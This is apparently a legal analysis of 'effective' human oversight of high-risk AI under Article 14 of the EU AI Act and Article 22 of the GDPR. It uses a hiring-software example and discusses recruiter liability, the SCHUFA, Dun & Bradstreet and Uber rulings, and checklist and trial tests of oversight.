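The directive also limits how far a manufacturer can shift blame to an overseer. If a pump defect and a doctor's mistake together injure a patient, the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the doctor. It may still try to recover part of the money from others under national law.

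Whether an overseer has to pay personally for harm depends largely on national law. In many member states, employers must compensate outsiders for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work, but may then try to recover the money from the employee. German courts generally spare employees who were only slightly negligent, divide the loss between employer and employee in cases of ordinary negligence, and usually make grossly negligent employees bear all of it. A recruiter who had far too many files to read would have a much stronger defence than one who watched videos instead of reading them. Overseers can also be held personally liable under national criminal law, for instance if a surgeon ignores an alarm and a patient dies.

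### Does accountability make overseers more careful?

Sterz and colleagues hypothesize that holding overseers accountable might make them pay closer attention, but might also discourage them from overriding the system. They add that accountability may cause stress. The low override rate in the Polish employment services is not clear evidence that accountability discourages overriding, because it could reflect pressure from managers as much as the duty to justify overrides.

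A simple calculation shows how blame could lead a recruiter to accept rankings they think are wrong. Let p be the recruiter's estimate of the chance that a ranking is wrong, A the blame they expect for accepting a wrong ranking, and O the blame for overriding a correct one. A recruiter who only wants to avoid blame will override when

p × A > (1 − p) × O, or equivalently p > O / (A + O)

If the recruiter would be blamed equally for wrongly accepting a ranking and wrongly overriding one, they override any ranking they think is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override would bring four times as much blame, they override only when they think the ranking is more than 80% likely to be wrong. They then accept a ranking they think is 70% likely to be wrong, because they can easily excuse that mistake by saying "the system ranked her 310th".

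After a scandal, accepting a wrong ranking might instead bring four times as much blame as a mistaken override, which would lower the threshold for overriding to 20%. The recruiter would then override many rankings that are probably correct, and the shortlists may get worse. More accountability could therefore make the recruiter override more or less often, depending on which mistakes managers notice and punish.

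Uber's phone ban and its unwatched cameras also suggest that accountability does little if nobody checks. An employer that does check could judge the recruiter on whether they read the CV and had a job-related reason for the decision. Judging them on how a new employee performs would be less fair, because a careful recruiter can still restore a candidate who later does badly in the job.

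## How have courts judged human involvement in automated decisions?

If a rejected job applicant sues, the court will want to know whether the recruiter actually read the applicant's CV, even if the employer's policy requires it. Courts cannot yet examine this under Article 14 of the AI Act, which applies from December 2027 at the earliest. The nearest case law concerns Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which restricts decisions that computers make about people without real human involvement.

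### What does Article 22 restrict?

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated this right as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person never objects.

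Recital 71 of the GDPR gives two examples of such decisions: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention". The employer therefore needs an exception if the ranking software emails rejections overnight before anyone looks at them. Article 22(2) allows three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. An employer that relies on contract or consent must at least let applicants obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

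If a recruiter is properly involved before the rejection goes out, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. If the software rejects people by itself under an exception, a recruiter has to be available to anyone who asks for a review.

### When is involvement "meaningful"?

Employers have an incentive to overstate their recruiters' role, because human involvement frees them from Article 22. National data protection authorities anticipated this in their joint guidelines on automated decisions, finalised in February 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the computer's results without actually influencing them, the decision is still solely automated.

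The guidelines require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. A recruiter who needs a manager's consent for every change lacks the authority, and one who does not know what the score measures probably lacks the competence. The data requirement helps the returning mother most, because a recruiter who sees only the software's list of past jobs has not considered her bookkeeping.

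Under the guidelines, a decision is not solely automated if the system produces what is in effect a recommendation, and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account before making the final decision. The guidelines set no minimum review time per case and no minimum share of recommendations that the reviewer must change.

One example in the guidelines resembles the recruiter's situation. An employer receives tens of thousands of applications for a post and cannot practically find suitable candidates without first sifting the applications automatically. Under the guidelines, automated decisions may then be necessary for entering into a contract. An employer with 400 applications a day might make the same argument, but it would have to explain why it could not hire more recruiters.

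If the argument succeeded, rejected applicants could still ask for a human review. The reviewer would have to assess all the relevant data thoroughly, including anything the applicant added. The returning mother could then describe her bookkeeping even if she had left it out of her application.

### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

SCHUFA calculates and supplies lenders with scores that predict how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

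Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint, and she sued it in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023 that a credit score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

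- The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
- Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, a form of automated processing.
- The effect on OQ was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank could not explain it because it generally lacked the information. The ruling makes such scoring unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided one, though that court had serious doubts.

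In this ruling, the CJEU gave little guidance on what a human reviewer has to do. As an analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders used the scores. It did not examine whether anyone at the bank had opened OQ's file, what they had read or how long they had taken.

This makes the ruling hard to apply to a recruiter who follows the ranking nearly every time. Suppose the recruiter rejects 297 of the 300 applicants whom the software ranks lowest. The software may have determined the result, or the recruiter may have read all 300 applications and agreed with 297 of the rankings. The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong" and does not address whether a careful independent review would change the answer. The guidelines suggest it should, because a reviewer who really weighs other factors has made their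 own decision.

It may also matter who runs the software. If the software firm calculates scores on its own servers and sends the employer only the results, the arrangement resembles SCHUFA's, and the firm might itself be making automated decisions. An employer that controls the scoring is responsible for both the score and the rejection, so the gap that worried the CJEU is smaller. In Baum and Laux's view, their distinction between approving and correcting helps frame the question of whether a ranking legally counts as a decision but does not answer it.

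### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: explaining the result

The second important CJEU judgment concerned a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An operator refused the contract to a customer, CK, because Dun & Bradstreet had rated her creditworthiness as insufficient in an automated assessment. In October 2019 an Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, or at least had not properly justified withholding it. The company had said that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It had also disclosed a score to her that indicated very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had rated her credit as insufficient.

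CK then tried to have the Austrian decision enforced, and the case reached the CJEU. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. A company cannot refuse to give one on the grounds that its system is complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

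The employer could give this kind of explanation by telling the returning mother what she would have scored without the three-year gap. It could not tell her that the software weighs all criteria equally if the software deducts 16 points for career gaps.

The CJEU reasoned that people need this right because they cannot effectively contest an automated decision, or give their own view of it, unless they understand the reasons for it. The reviewer who hears the objection also needs to understand those reasons, or they can only repeat the result.

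A company that considers the information a trade secret must still give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access where it would reveal a business secret. An employer could be unable to comply if a software firm does not share its scoring method with the employer.

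The dispute did not involve a human reviewer, so the judgment does not address how much review is enough. The right it describes belongs to people subject to automated decisions under Article 22, so an applicant whose recruiter really made the decision may have to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act instead. It gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions based on the output of an Annex III system, even if a person made the final decision.

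### The Uber and Ola drivers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal came closest to judging human oversight itself in three cases it decided on 4 April 2023. In one, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to the case summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the drivers lost access to the work and much of their income through a notice, without any personal contact. The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber told them the decision was final.

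Uber argued that people had made the decisions. It said that software only detected possible fraud, and that a specialised team then investigated the facts using internal protocols and its own experience. Two members of the team had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. In 2021 the district court found "meaningful human intervention" on the basis of Uber's explanation, according to the law firm De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

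The appeal court disagreed. It found that the reviews were only a symbolic act, as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports, and therefore held that the deactivations were based solely on automated processing. It also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions. Almost two years later, the CJEU was more cautious about trade secrets, leaving authorities and courts to balance the competing interests case by case.

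In the other two cases, drivers sought information about how the platforms managed them. Drivers in the second Uber case asked about ride matching, upfront pricing and average ratings, according to WageIndicator. Drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, asked about ride allocation, their "earning profile" and a "fraud probability score" (WageIndicator). The court had to decide whether such processes affected drivers significantly enough to fall under Article 22. It held that ride allocation, pricing, ratings and fraud scores could all be automated decisions, even though none directly ends a driver's work.

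Uber did not comply in time with the order to provide information. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

The reversal on appeal is the most useful part of the dispute for Article 14. Uber had described a process with trained staff, written protocols and two reviewers who had to agree. This sounds like good oversight, and it convinced the lower court but not the appeal court. Courts are therefore likely to ask employers for evidence of what their reviewers did in the disputed cases. The ruling came from one national appeal court, though, and courts in other countries do not have to follow it.

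### A fine without a reviewer

More recently, in August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. The case began with a 2020 complaint by a French human rights group on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the CNIL, France's data protection authority. The penalty would be the second-largest yet under the GDPR, Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

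The decision covered temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human had taken part in any of them, so the case was easier than the 2023 one and does not help decide how much involvement would have been enough. But it shows that temporary measures can fall under Article 22, since a suspended driver cannot earn anything through the platform.

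### Will the EU change the rule?

The European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus on data, which is separate from the law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. This could make it easier for employers to justify automatic rejections.

The Council, which represents the member states, seems to have dropped this change early in 2026. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that the first compromise text no longer appeared to contain it. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) but has not yet reached a deal with Parliament. The existing Article 22 was still in force in early December 2026.

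### What carries over to Article 14?

Neither the guidelines nor the judgments bind a court interpreting "effectively" in the AI Act, but some of their reasoning is easy to apply to it. The guidelines require reviewers to have authority and competence, which matches the wording of Article 26(2). They also require reviewers to consider all the relevant data, which supports the argument that the recruiter needs access to the original CV. The Amsterdam ruling supports examining what overseers actually do, not just their job titles and written procedures, although Article 14 is addressed to the provider, who does not supervise the overseers.

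The biggest difference between the two articles is their standard for human involvement. Baum and Laux argue that Article 22, as worded, concerns whether a human was present in the decision chain, while Article 14 concerns whether the human was an effective overseer. Their contrast fits the text of Article 22 better than its application, because the guidelines and the Amsterdam court both require more than a formal human presence. But even meaningful involvement in one decision is different from effective oversight of a system.

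| | Article 22 GDPR | Article 14 AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The organisation responsible for the decision, here usually the employer | The provider, with related duties for the employer in Article 26 |
| What it covers | One decision about one person | A high-risk system throughout its use |
| Central question | Did the decision rest solely on automated processing? | Can people effectively oversee the system? |
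| Effect of consent | Explicit consent can permit the decision | Consent does not remove the duty |

An employer's hiring decisions can fall outside Article 22 even if its software fails Article 14. Suppose a recruiter reads every CV in full, weighs the software's score against other factors and makes each decision, so the decisions are not solely automated. But the software firm has never disclosed that career gaps lower the score, and the software has no way to override a wrong rank or stop the ranking. The recruiter may be influenced by a penalty they don't know about, and having a person decide would do little to help applicants.

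Oversight can also be effective under Article 14 when the decisions are still solely automated under Article 22. Suppose the software automatically rejects 360 of the day's 400 applicants, but the letters go out only after two weeks. Before then, a trained recruiter reads a random sample, watches the figures for different groups, and can withdraw any rejection or stop the system. This might be effective oversight, and Baum and Laux think a well-designed arrangement like this can protect people better than a person who approves everything. But nobody has considered most of the 360 applicants individually, so their rejections are solely automated decisions. The employer therefore needs an exception under Article 22 and has to offer a human review to those who ask for one.

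The articles also give the returning mother different remedies. Under the GDPR, she can sue the employer and claim compensation for damage caused by an unlawful automated decision. The AI Act lets her complain to a market surveillance authority instead.

She might wait a long time for an authoritative answer under either law. OQ complained to the Hessian authority in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled more than five years later. If a complaint about Article 14 were filed in December 2027 and took as long, the judgment would come in early 2033.

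## Is effectiveness judged by design or by results?

Software firms and employers will have to decide what "effectively" requires of them long before a court rules on it. A court could examine the tools the recruiter had, or it could count the wrong rankings the recruiter caught with them. The two tests will often give the same answer, because bad tools lead to bad results, but not always.

Suppose the ranking system provides for everything listed in Article 14(4). The instructions disclose the penalty for career gaps, an on-screen notice warns of automation bias, every score comes with an explanation, and recruiters can override any rank or stop the ranking. The software firm has sold the system to ten employers. At each employer, the system gets 20 of the day's 400 rankings wrong, and the recruiter corrects four and misses 16.

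### Three readings of one case

On a feature-list reading, the firm complies because it has supplied what overseers need under Article 14(4), and how recruiters use it is the employers' responsibility. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* shows how this could work in practice. It lists questions for providers, including whether they identified oversight measures before the sale, built in mandatory steps for human intervention, and gave deployers instructions. A firm could answer yes to all three without ever watching a recruiter use its software. It would find it harder to answer another question on the list, whether the measures it leaves to the deployer are "appropriate and feasible".

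Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that checklists may lead people to assume compliance even when oversight does not work. They add that, without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could pass, because a firm can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best possible.

Under a realistic-use reading, the test is whether the people likely to oversee the system could do so effectively in the conditions they are likely to face. A feature counts only if an ordinary, properly trained recruiter could use it to find wrong rankings. Whether the firm complies then depends on why the recruiters miss 16 of them. Explanations that take ten minutes each to read would count against the firm, but it probably complies if the recruiters could easily find the errors and spend the day on their phones instead.

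On a results reading, the oversight is ineffective because most of the harm still happens, regardless of what the recruiters saw on their screens. The definition by Gaube and colleagues fits this reading and also counts harm that people cause by intervening. If the recruiter who corrects four wrong rankings also makes six correct ones wrong, there are 22 errors that day, two more than if nobody had checked.

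Even without the spoiled rankings, whether the oversight counts as effective depends on what the result is compared with. Compared with the software running alone, the recruiter has cut errors by a fifth, to 16 a day. If the employer's staff used to make 40 errors a day without the software, the improvement looks even larger, but not for mothers returning to work if most of the 16 errors affect them. An authority might instead ask whether 16 errors a day is tolerable. Article 14 does not specify which comparison to make.

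In the terms used so far, the feature-list and realistic-use readings lead to design-based tests, and the results reading leads to an outcome-based one.

### "Designed", "can be" and "enabled"

The wording of Article 14 favours design. Paragraph 1 requires providers to have "designed and developed" a system so that people "can" oversee it, and paragraph 4 requires that overseers "are enabled" to do certain things. The article does not require them to catch any particular share of errors. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), which models penalties for failed oversight mathematically, also interprets Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present.

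These words count against judging effectiveness by results, but they give only limited support to the view that a list of features is enough. Enabling someone to do something means making them able to do it, and a firm that supplies a 300-page manual has not enabled a busy recruiter to interpret a score. And if any working set of controls were enough, the word "effectively" would add nothing to "can be overseen".

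The firm's best textual argument for the feature list would be that paragraph 4 begins "For the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3", so the list already spells out what "effectively" means. But paragraph 2 includes the aim of reducing risks, and a list that implements paragraph 2 should be read with that aim in mind. Sterz and colleagues treat the items on the list as indicators of effectiveness that are too vague to settle a specific case. They read "effectively" as a minimum threshold, which oversight measures meet only if they are "capable of achieving" the reduction of risk.

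Baum and colleagues argue that if stepping in during operation is not enough to oversee an AI agent, its provider would have to build in a way for someone to set and revise the agent's rules in advance. The provider could leave this out if effectiveness required only the features on the list.

Paragraph 3 supports the realistic-use reading more directly, because the measures a provider leaves to the deployer must be "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer". A rule that the recruiter must read every CV in full is hardly appropriate when the firm advertises that the software lets one person handle 400 applications a day.

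### Can a provider answer for its customers' staff?

The firm has to assess whether its system conforms to the Act before selling it, and for recruitment software it generally does this itself. No customer's recruiter has yet caught or missed any of the system's errors, so the firm cannot certify results. *The European commitment to human-centered technology* says it is unclear how requirements such as human oversight should be assessed and who should verify them. But the timing is a problem only if effectiveness is judged by customers' results, because the firm can ask trial users to oversee the system before it sells the first licence.

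The provider also has little control over what happens at the employer. Suppose one employer gives its recruiter 96 applications a day and another gives its recruiter 400. The first recruiter catches three quarters of the errors and the second catches a fifth. If effectiveness were judged strictly by results, the same software would comply at one employer but not at the other. That fits badly with the requirement that the provider draw up one declaration of conformity for the product, not one for each customer.

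Article 9, on risk management, supports this argument up to a point. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. But it also requires the provider to consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect the deployer to have, and the context in which the deployer will presumably use the system. Employers buy ranking software because they have more applications than they can read. The provider can't prevent an employer from overloading a recruiter, but it can expect recruiters to be in a hurry and design the screen for that.

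### What does Article 82 prove?

Article 82 applies when a market surveillance authority has evaluated a high-risk system and found that it complies with the Act but "nevertheless presents a risk" to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests (reproduced in RGPD's *Compliant AI systems which present a risk*). The authority must then require the company responsible to take appropriate measures to remove that risk.

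Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk, so it would have nothing to apply to if compliance meant that no harm remained. This rules out the most extreme results reading, on which any remaining harm proves a breach, but it does not show that a list of design features is enough. A system could satisfy a demanding test of oversight and still present a risk, because even good overseers miss some errors or because the risk has nothing to do with oversight. For example, an insulin pump may leak even if it has an excellent alarm and a well-trained nurse monitors it.

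Article 82 also makes the choice between the readings matter less. An authority that found no breach of Article 14 could still order the software firm to address the 16 missed errors. But the firm would avoid a fine for breaching Article 14, and the order would come only after the authority had discovered the problem, when the software might already have ranked thousands of applicants.

### The purpose of oversight and its practical effect

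The case for judging effectiveness by results starts with Article 14(2), which states that oversight "shall aim to prevent or minimise" risks. Oversight that misses 16 of 20 errors does little to minimise risk. But the paragraph sets an aim and does not require that it be achieved. Article 1 (reproduced in ETO AGORA) does not settle the question either. It refers to a "high level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights, but also to improving the internal market and supporting innovation, so both sides can cite it.

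The Court of Justice's approach to interpreting EU law provides a stronger argument. When a provision can be read in more than one way, the Court tends to prefer the reading that gives it practical effect, a principle known as *effet utile*. In the SCHUFA case, its concern about a gap in protection reflects similar thinking.

Laux and Ruschemeier reason in much the same way, though they don't use the term. They argue that providers must check whether overseers actually become aware of automation bias, and that if the bias does occur, its occurrence could be evidence that the provider or deployer failed in its duty.

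The principle of practical effect is a good argument against the feature-list reading, which would let a firm comply even though oversight fails at all ten of its customers. It is less persuasive for the results reading, because it helps a court choose between meanings the words allow, and "can be overseen" does not ordinarily mean "are overseen". A breach can also lead to a heavy fine. Under EU law, companies must be able to foresee what they will be punished for, and the firm cannot foresee how its next customer will treat its recruiters.

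Laux and Ruschemeier's point about evidence fits the realistic-use reading just as well. If recruiters at ten unrelated employers all miss most of the errors, a fault in the software is a likelier explanation than ten separate cases of bad management. Under this reading, the results help to show whether effective oversight was possible, but they do not define it.

The Act's mixed origins may explain why lawyers can defend either approach. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the Act combines product safety law, which compares measurable harm with a baseline of acceptable risk, with the protection of fundamental rights, which depends on whether an interference is proportionate. A firm can reasonably plan for an average error rate, but the returning mother has a right not to suffer discrimination even if that average is low.

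### Testing before the sale

The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity, as Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system* shows. A single overlooked applicant therefore proves little about whether the recruiter's oversight reduces risk. It is much better evidence if the recruiter misses 16 out of 20 errors day after day.

Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before selling it, against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The tests must ensure that the system complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The provider must also judge that the residual risk (the risk that remains after all its measures) is acceptable.

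These provisions make it hard for a firm to rely on recruiters without checking what they can do. Suppose the firm assumes in its risk assessment that recruiters will catch 18 of the 20 daily errors, and accepts the remaining two. If recruiters catch only four, 16 errors remain. The firm may have met every item on the feature list, but it had no basis for judging the remaining risk acceptable.

Still, Article 9 does not make Article 14 a guarantee of results. The provider sets its own thresholds, the tests "may" take place in real-world conditions but need not, and the Act gives no figure for acceptable residual risk. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for adjusting human oversight and other requirements to how severe and uncertain the risks are. Under such criteria, an authority might tolerate two missed errors a day in a ranking system but not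 in an insulin pump.

### Monitoring and enforcement after the sale

Under Article 72, the provider must keep collecting and analysing performance data to evaluate whether the system still meets the requirements for high-risk systems. This duty is perhaps the best argument in the Act against judging oversight by a list of features. If compliance with Article 14 depended only on having a stop button and an override, the provider could confirm it by checking that both still worked, without performance data. Under Recital 73, people should similarly be able to address a system's impacts "over the system's lifecycle".

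Monitoring provides limited evidence because the data may come from employers, who may know how many rankings their recruiters changed but not how many errors the recruiters missed. A firm that never asks about missed errors could remain unaware of them for years. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* therefore includes a question on whether the provider and deployer have an ongoing feedback mechanism to refine oversight as new risks emerge.

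Authorities can also act on bad results. Article 79 requires a market surveillance authority to evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to consider that the system presents a risk. If the authority finds a breach, it must order the company to correct the problem, withdraw the system or recall it. A serious incident can lead to a faster response, since the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of being notified, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, which reproduces this part of the Act.

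But the evaluation under Article 79 is about compliance, so the authority still has to decide what Article 14 requires. Poor results can lead to an evaluation, but they don't determine its outcome. If they did, the authority could never make the finding described in Article 82, that a system complies but still presents a risk.

Article 79 counts against the feature list in one respect, because it includes shortcomings in the harmonised standards among the possible reasons for a breach. A firm could thus fully follow a standard on human oversight and still have a system that fails the Act's requirements. Sterz and colleagues warn that technical standards based on the vague list in Article 14(4) might not withstand legal scrutiny, since courts would still have to examine whether the oversight measures were effective.

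### Does the answer differ for provider and employer?

Unlike Article 14, Article 26 requires that overseers already "have" the necessary competence and training. An authority can therefore assess the actual recruiter under Article 26, while under Article 14 it has to consider the kind of recruiter the firm should have expected.

Even so, Article 26(2) does not require the recruiter to catch a certain number of errors, and it does not repeat the word "effectively". *Regulating AI Agents* criticises the Act for placing only minimal obligations on deployers to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. An employer might argue that its only duty is to appoint a qualified recruiter, but the Article requires "necessary" competence and support, which most naturally means necessary for effective oversight.

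The employer is also in a better position than the firm to improve the results. It sets the workload, sees the overrides and can ask the recruiter what went wrong. The same 16 missed errors can therefore have different legal consequences depending on their cause. On the realistic-use reading, they might look like this:

| Why recruiters miss 16 errors | Software firm | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| The explanations take too long to read at work | Probably breaches Article 14 | May comply, but must suspend the system once it has reason to consider it a risk |
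| The instructions set a limit of 96 applications a day, and the employer assigns 400 | Probably complies, unless it should have expected employers to ignore the limit | Probably breaches Article 26 |
| Even trained recruiters with plenty of time cannot tell which rankings are wrong | Breaches Article 14, because nobody can oversee the system effectively | Must suspend the system once it has reason to consider it a risk |

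Before the Act was final, the legal scholar Lena Enqvist examined what the Commission's proposal required to be overseen, when, and by whom (*'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, 2023). Enqvist found gaps on these points and discussed the consequences of trusting providers too much to secure the infrastructure for oversight. According to the summary in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), Enqvist argues that the results of oversight can vary a great deal with the process, the person and the moment chosen.

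The provider still makes much of that choice. The software firm decides whether the recruiter sees the original CV or only a score, whether the score appears before or after the recruiter's own judgment, and which measures to leave to the employer. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, also found that the Act gave little guidance on how to achieve effective oversight and did not fully define developers' duties.

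Sterz and colleagues note that in the Commission's proposal, the requirement that overseers have competence, training and authority appeared only in a non-binding recital. The final Act makes deployers legally responsible for meeting it. This partly addresses Enqvist's concern, since the provider is no longer the only one with a legal duty to make oversight work. But the employer can't train a recruiter to notice a problem that the software doesn't show.

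### Does an oversight rule legitimise flawed systems?

Green argues that a rule on government algorithms may be worse than no rule if it is easy to satisfy but does not work. The argument is based on an analysis of 41 policy documents from around the world, including Article 22 of the GDPR and a Canadian directive that emphasises human discretion.

Green cites evidence suggesting that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. Green concludes that the policies provide a false sense of security and make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing what is wrong with them.

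Suppose a city council hesitates to buy the ranking system because it has heard that the software penalises mothers. The firm points out that a recruiter can override every score, so the council buys the system. The recruiter then misses 16 of 20 errors. Without the promise of oversight, the council might have bought nothing, or insisted that the firm remove the penalty first. Comparing the 16 errors with the 20 that the software would make alone leaves out both possibilities.

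The objection is most damaging to the feature-list reading, which would let the firm call its oversight compliant with EU law. The results reading would eventually expose the failure, but only after the council had rejected many applicants. Green proposes that public agencies prove their oversight works, and obtain democratic approval, before adopting an algorithm. This would provide the evidence earlier. An agency would also have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all.

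*Human oversight done right*, a policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW, made a similar suggestion about the draft AI Act. It recommended revising Article 14 to acknowledge that people often struggle to assess an algorithm's recommendations, and testing empirically whether human oversight is suitable for preventing harmful outcomes. The final Article 14 contains no explicit requirement of this kind. The omission is only weak evidence that lawmakers chose design over results, because they may have thought that the word "effectively" and the tests in Article 9 already covered the point.

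Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence on oversight is mixed, but warn against abandoning oversight because of it. People have caught errors made by automated systems, and researchers are learning which designs help them. They think critics and supporters need a clear idea of what effective oversight is before they can discuss it productively. Their warning is fair for some of the experiments, since the failure of overseers who can see only a score is weak evidence about overseers who can open the CV. But they do not answer Green's question of what an agency should do in the meantime, and a clearer definition will not help applicants whom the city rejects before anyone has tested the oversight.

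Laux instead accepts that overseers are unreliable and proposes building institutions around that assumption. The idea comes from democratic government, which does not rely on officials always being competent and well-meaning. For the city, this might mean having someone outside the recruitment department regularly check the recruiter's work. The city would not need proof in advance that the recruiter can catch most errors, but it would need a way to find out if the recruiter doesn't.

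The Act also partly answers Green. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and oversight is meant in particular for the risks that remain. So if the firm can remove the penalty for career gaps, it may not leave the penalty in place and count on recruiters to correct it. It also may not sell a high-risk system in the EU if nobody can effectively oversee it.

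The remaining difference from Green's proposal is who must be convinced. The software firm assesses its own recruitment system. The city must notify the authority of the results of its fundamental rights assessment, but it does not need public approval or evidence that its recruiters can catch the system's errors.

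## How can effective oversight be tested?

A city could use a checklist or a trial to assess its recruiters' oversight of hiring software. With a checklist, an auditor confirms, for example, that the recruiters have had training and that the software has a stop button. In a trial, recruiters work on rankings that contain known errors, and the tester counts how many they correct. Langer, Lazar and Baum expect tests of compliance with Article 14 to fall between these two extremes.

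### What can a checklist show?

The sample checklist items in their 2025 paper come almost directly from Article 14. The auditor asks whether someone has made the overseer aware of their tendency to overtrust AI, whether the overseer has had adequate training in the system's capacities and limitations, and whether there is a stop button. The auditor can test the stop button by pressing it. The first two questions are harder to answer, because a signed attendance sheet does not prove that the overseer understood the training.

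Making a list more detailed helps only to a limited extent. A list could also specify the overseer's skills or maximum shift length, but Langer, Lazar and Baum see no natural end to such additions. It is also unclear how often an auditor should repeat the check, or whether signs of a breach should trigger a new one.

AESIA lists 32 documents that providers and deployers can prepare on oversight and related requirements. They include a governance model, user manuals for the monitoring screen and a description of how to stop the system. One is a manual for the forced-error mode, but none is expressly a record of how staff performed when the deployer used it. A company could therefore prepare all 32 documents without knowing whether its overseers catch errors.

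To complete the template by Gaube and colleagues, an organisation has to describe, rather than tick off, how its warning tools might fail, who has the authority to halt the system and how overseers decide whether to step in. The researchers found that good answers required people who knew the job, people who knew the technology and people who knew AI governance and ethics. Filling in the template can reveal a missing role before anyone starts work, but the completed template still only describes the plan. Gaube and colleagues list testing whether oversight meets legal requirements as an open problem.

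### What does a trial involve?

Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a kind of trial in which overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately. A trial can also compare designs. For example, one group of recruiters could see only the score and its explanation, while another could also open the original CV. If the second group corrects many more errors, the software firm has a good reason to include the CV.

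The Dagstuhl seminar's working group on evaluation suggested further measures, according to the report by Langer and colleagues, including how long an intervention takes to resolve a problem, how much mental effort oversight requires, what it costs, and how the AI performs with and without it. The group also recommended combining figures with qualitative methods, such as interviews. In an interview, a recruiter who missed an error can explain whether they misread the CV or never opened it.

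Gaube and colleagues' account of monitoring helps explain the answers. Overseers need to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. If the screen never showed the returning mother's bookkeeping work, the firm has to change the screen. If the recruiter read about the work but thought it didn't count, they need training.

Trials are expensive. If recruiters take five minutes per application, a test with 1,000 applications takes more than 83 hours of their time. The firm also needs someone to design the study and analyse the results, usually a specialist in psychology or human-computer interaction. A large provider can spread that cost over many customers, but a small one may struggle to pay for it.

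Trials can also give misleading results. A recruiter who knows that researchers are watching may read more carefully than usual. Results from one setting may not apply to another. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that overseers of autonomous vehicles may have to stay vigilant for long periods, while those in hiring or credit scoring may need training in ethical reasoning. Even for the same ranking system, a trial at 96 applications a day is weak evidence of how well a recruiter would handle 400. It is also unclear whether a firm should repeat the trial after every software update or change of staff.

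Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two methods by running a trial where the checklist gives no clear answer. For the ranking system, a checklist could confirm that an override changes the hiring manager's list, and a trial could then measure whether recruiters override the ranking for the right applicants.

### Measuring hits and false alarms

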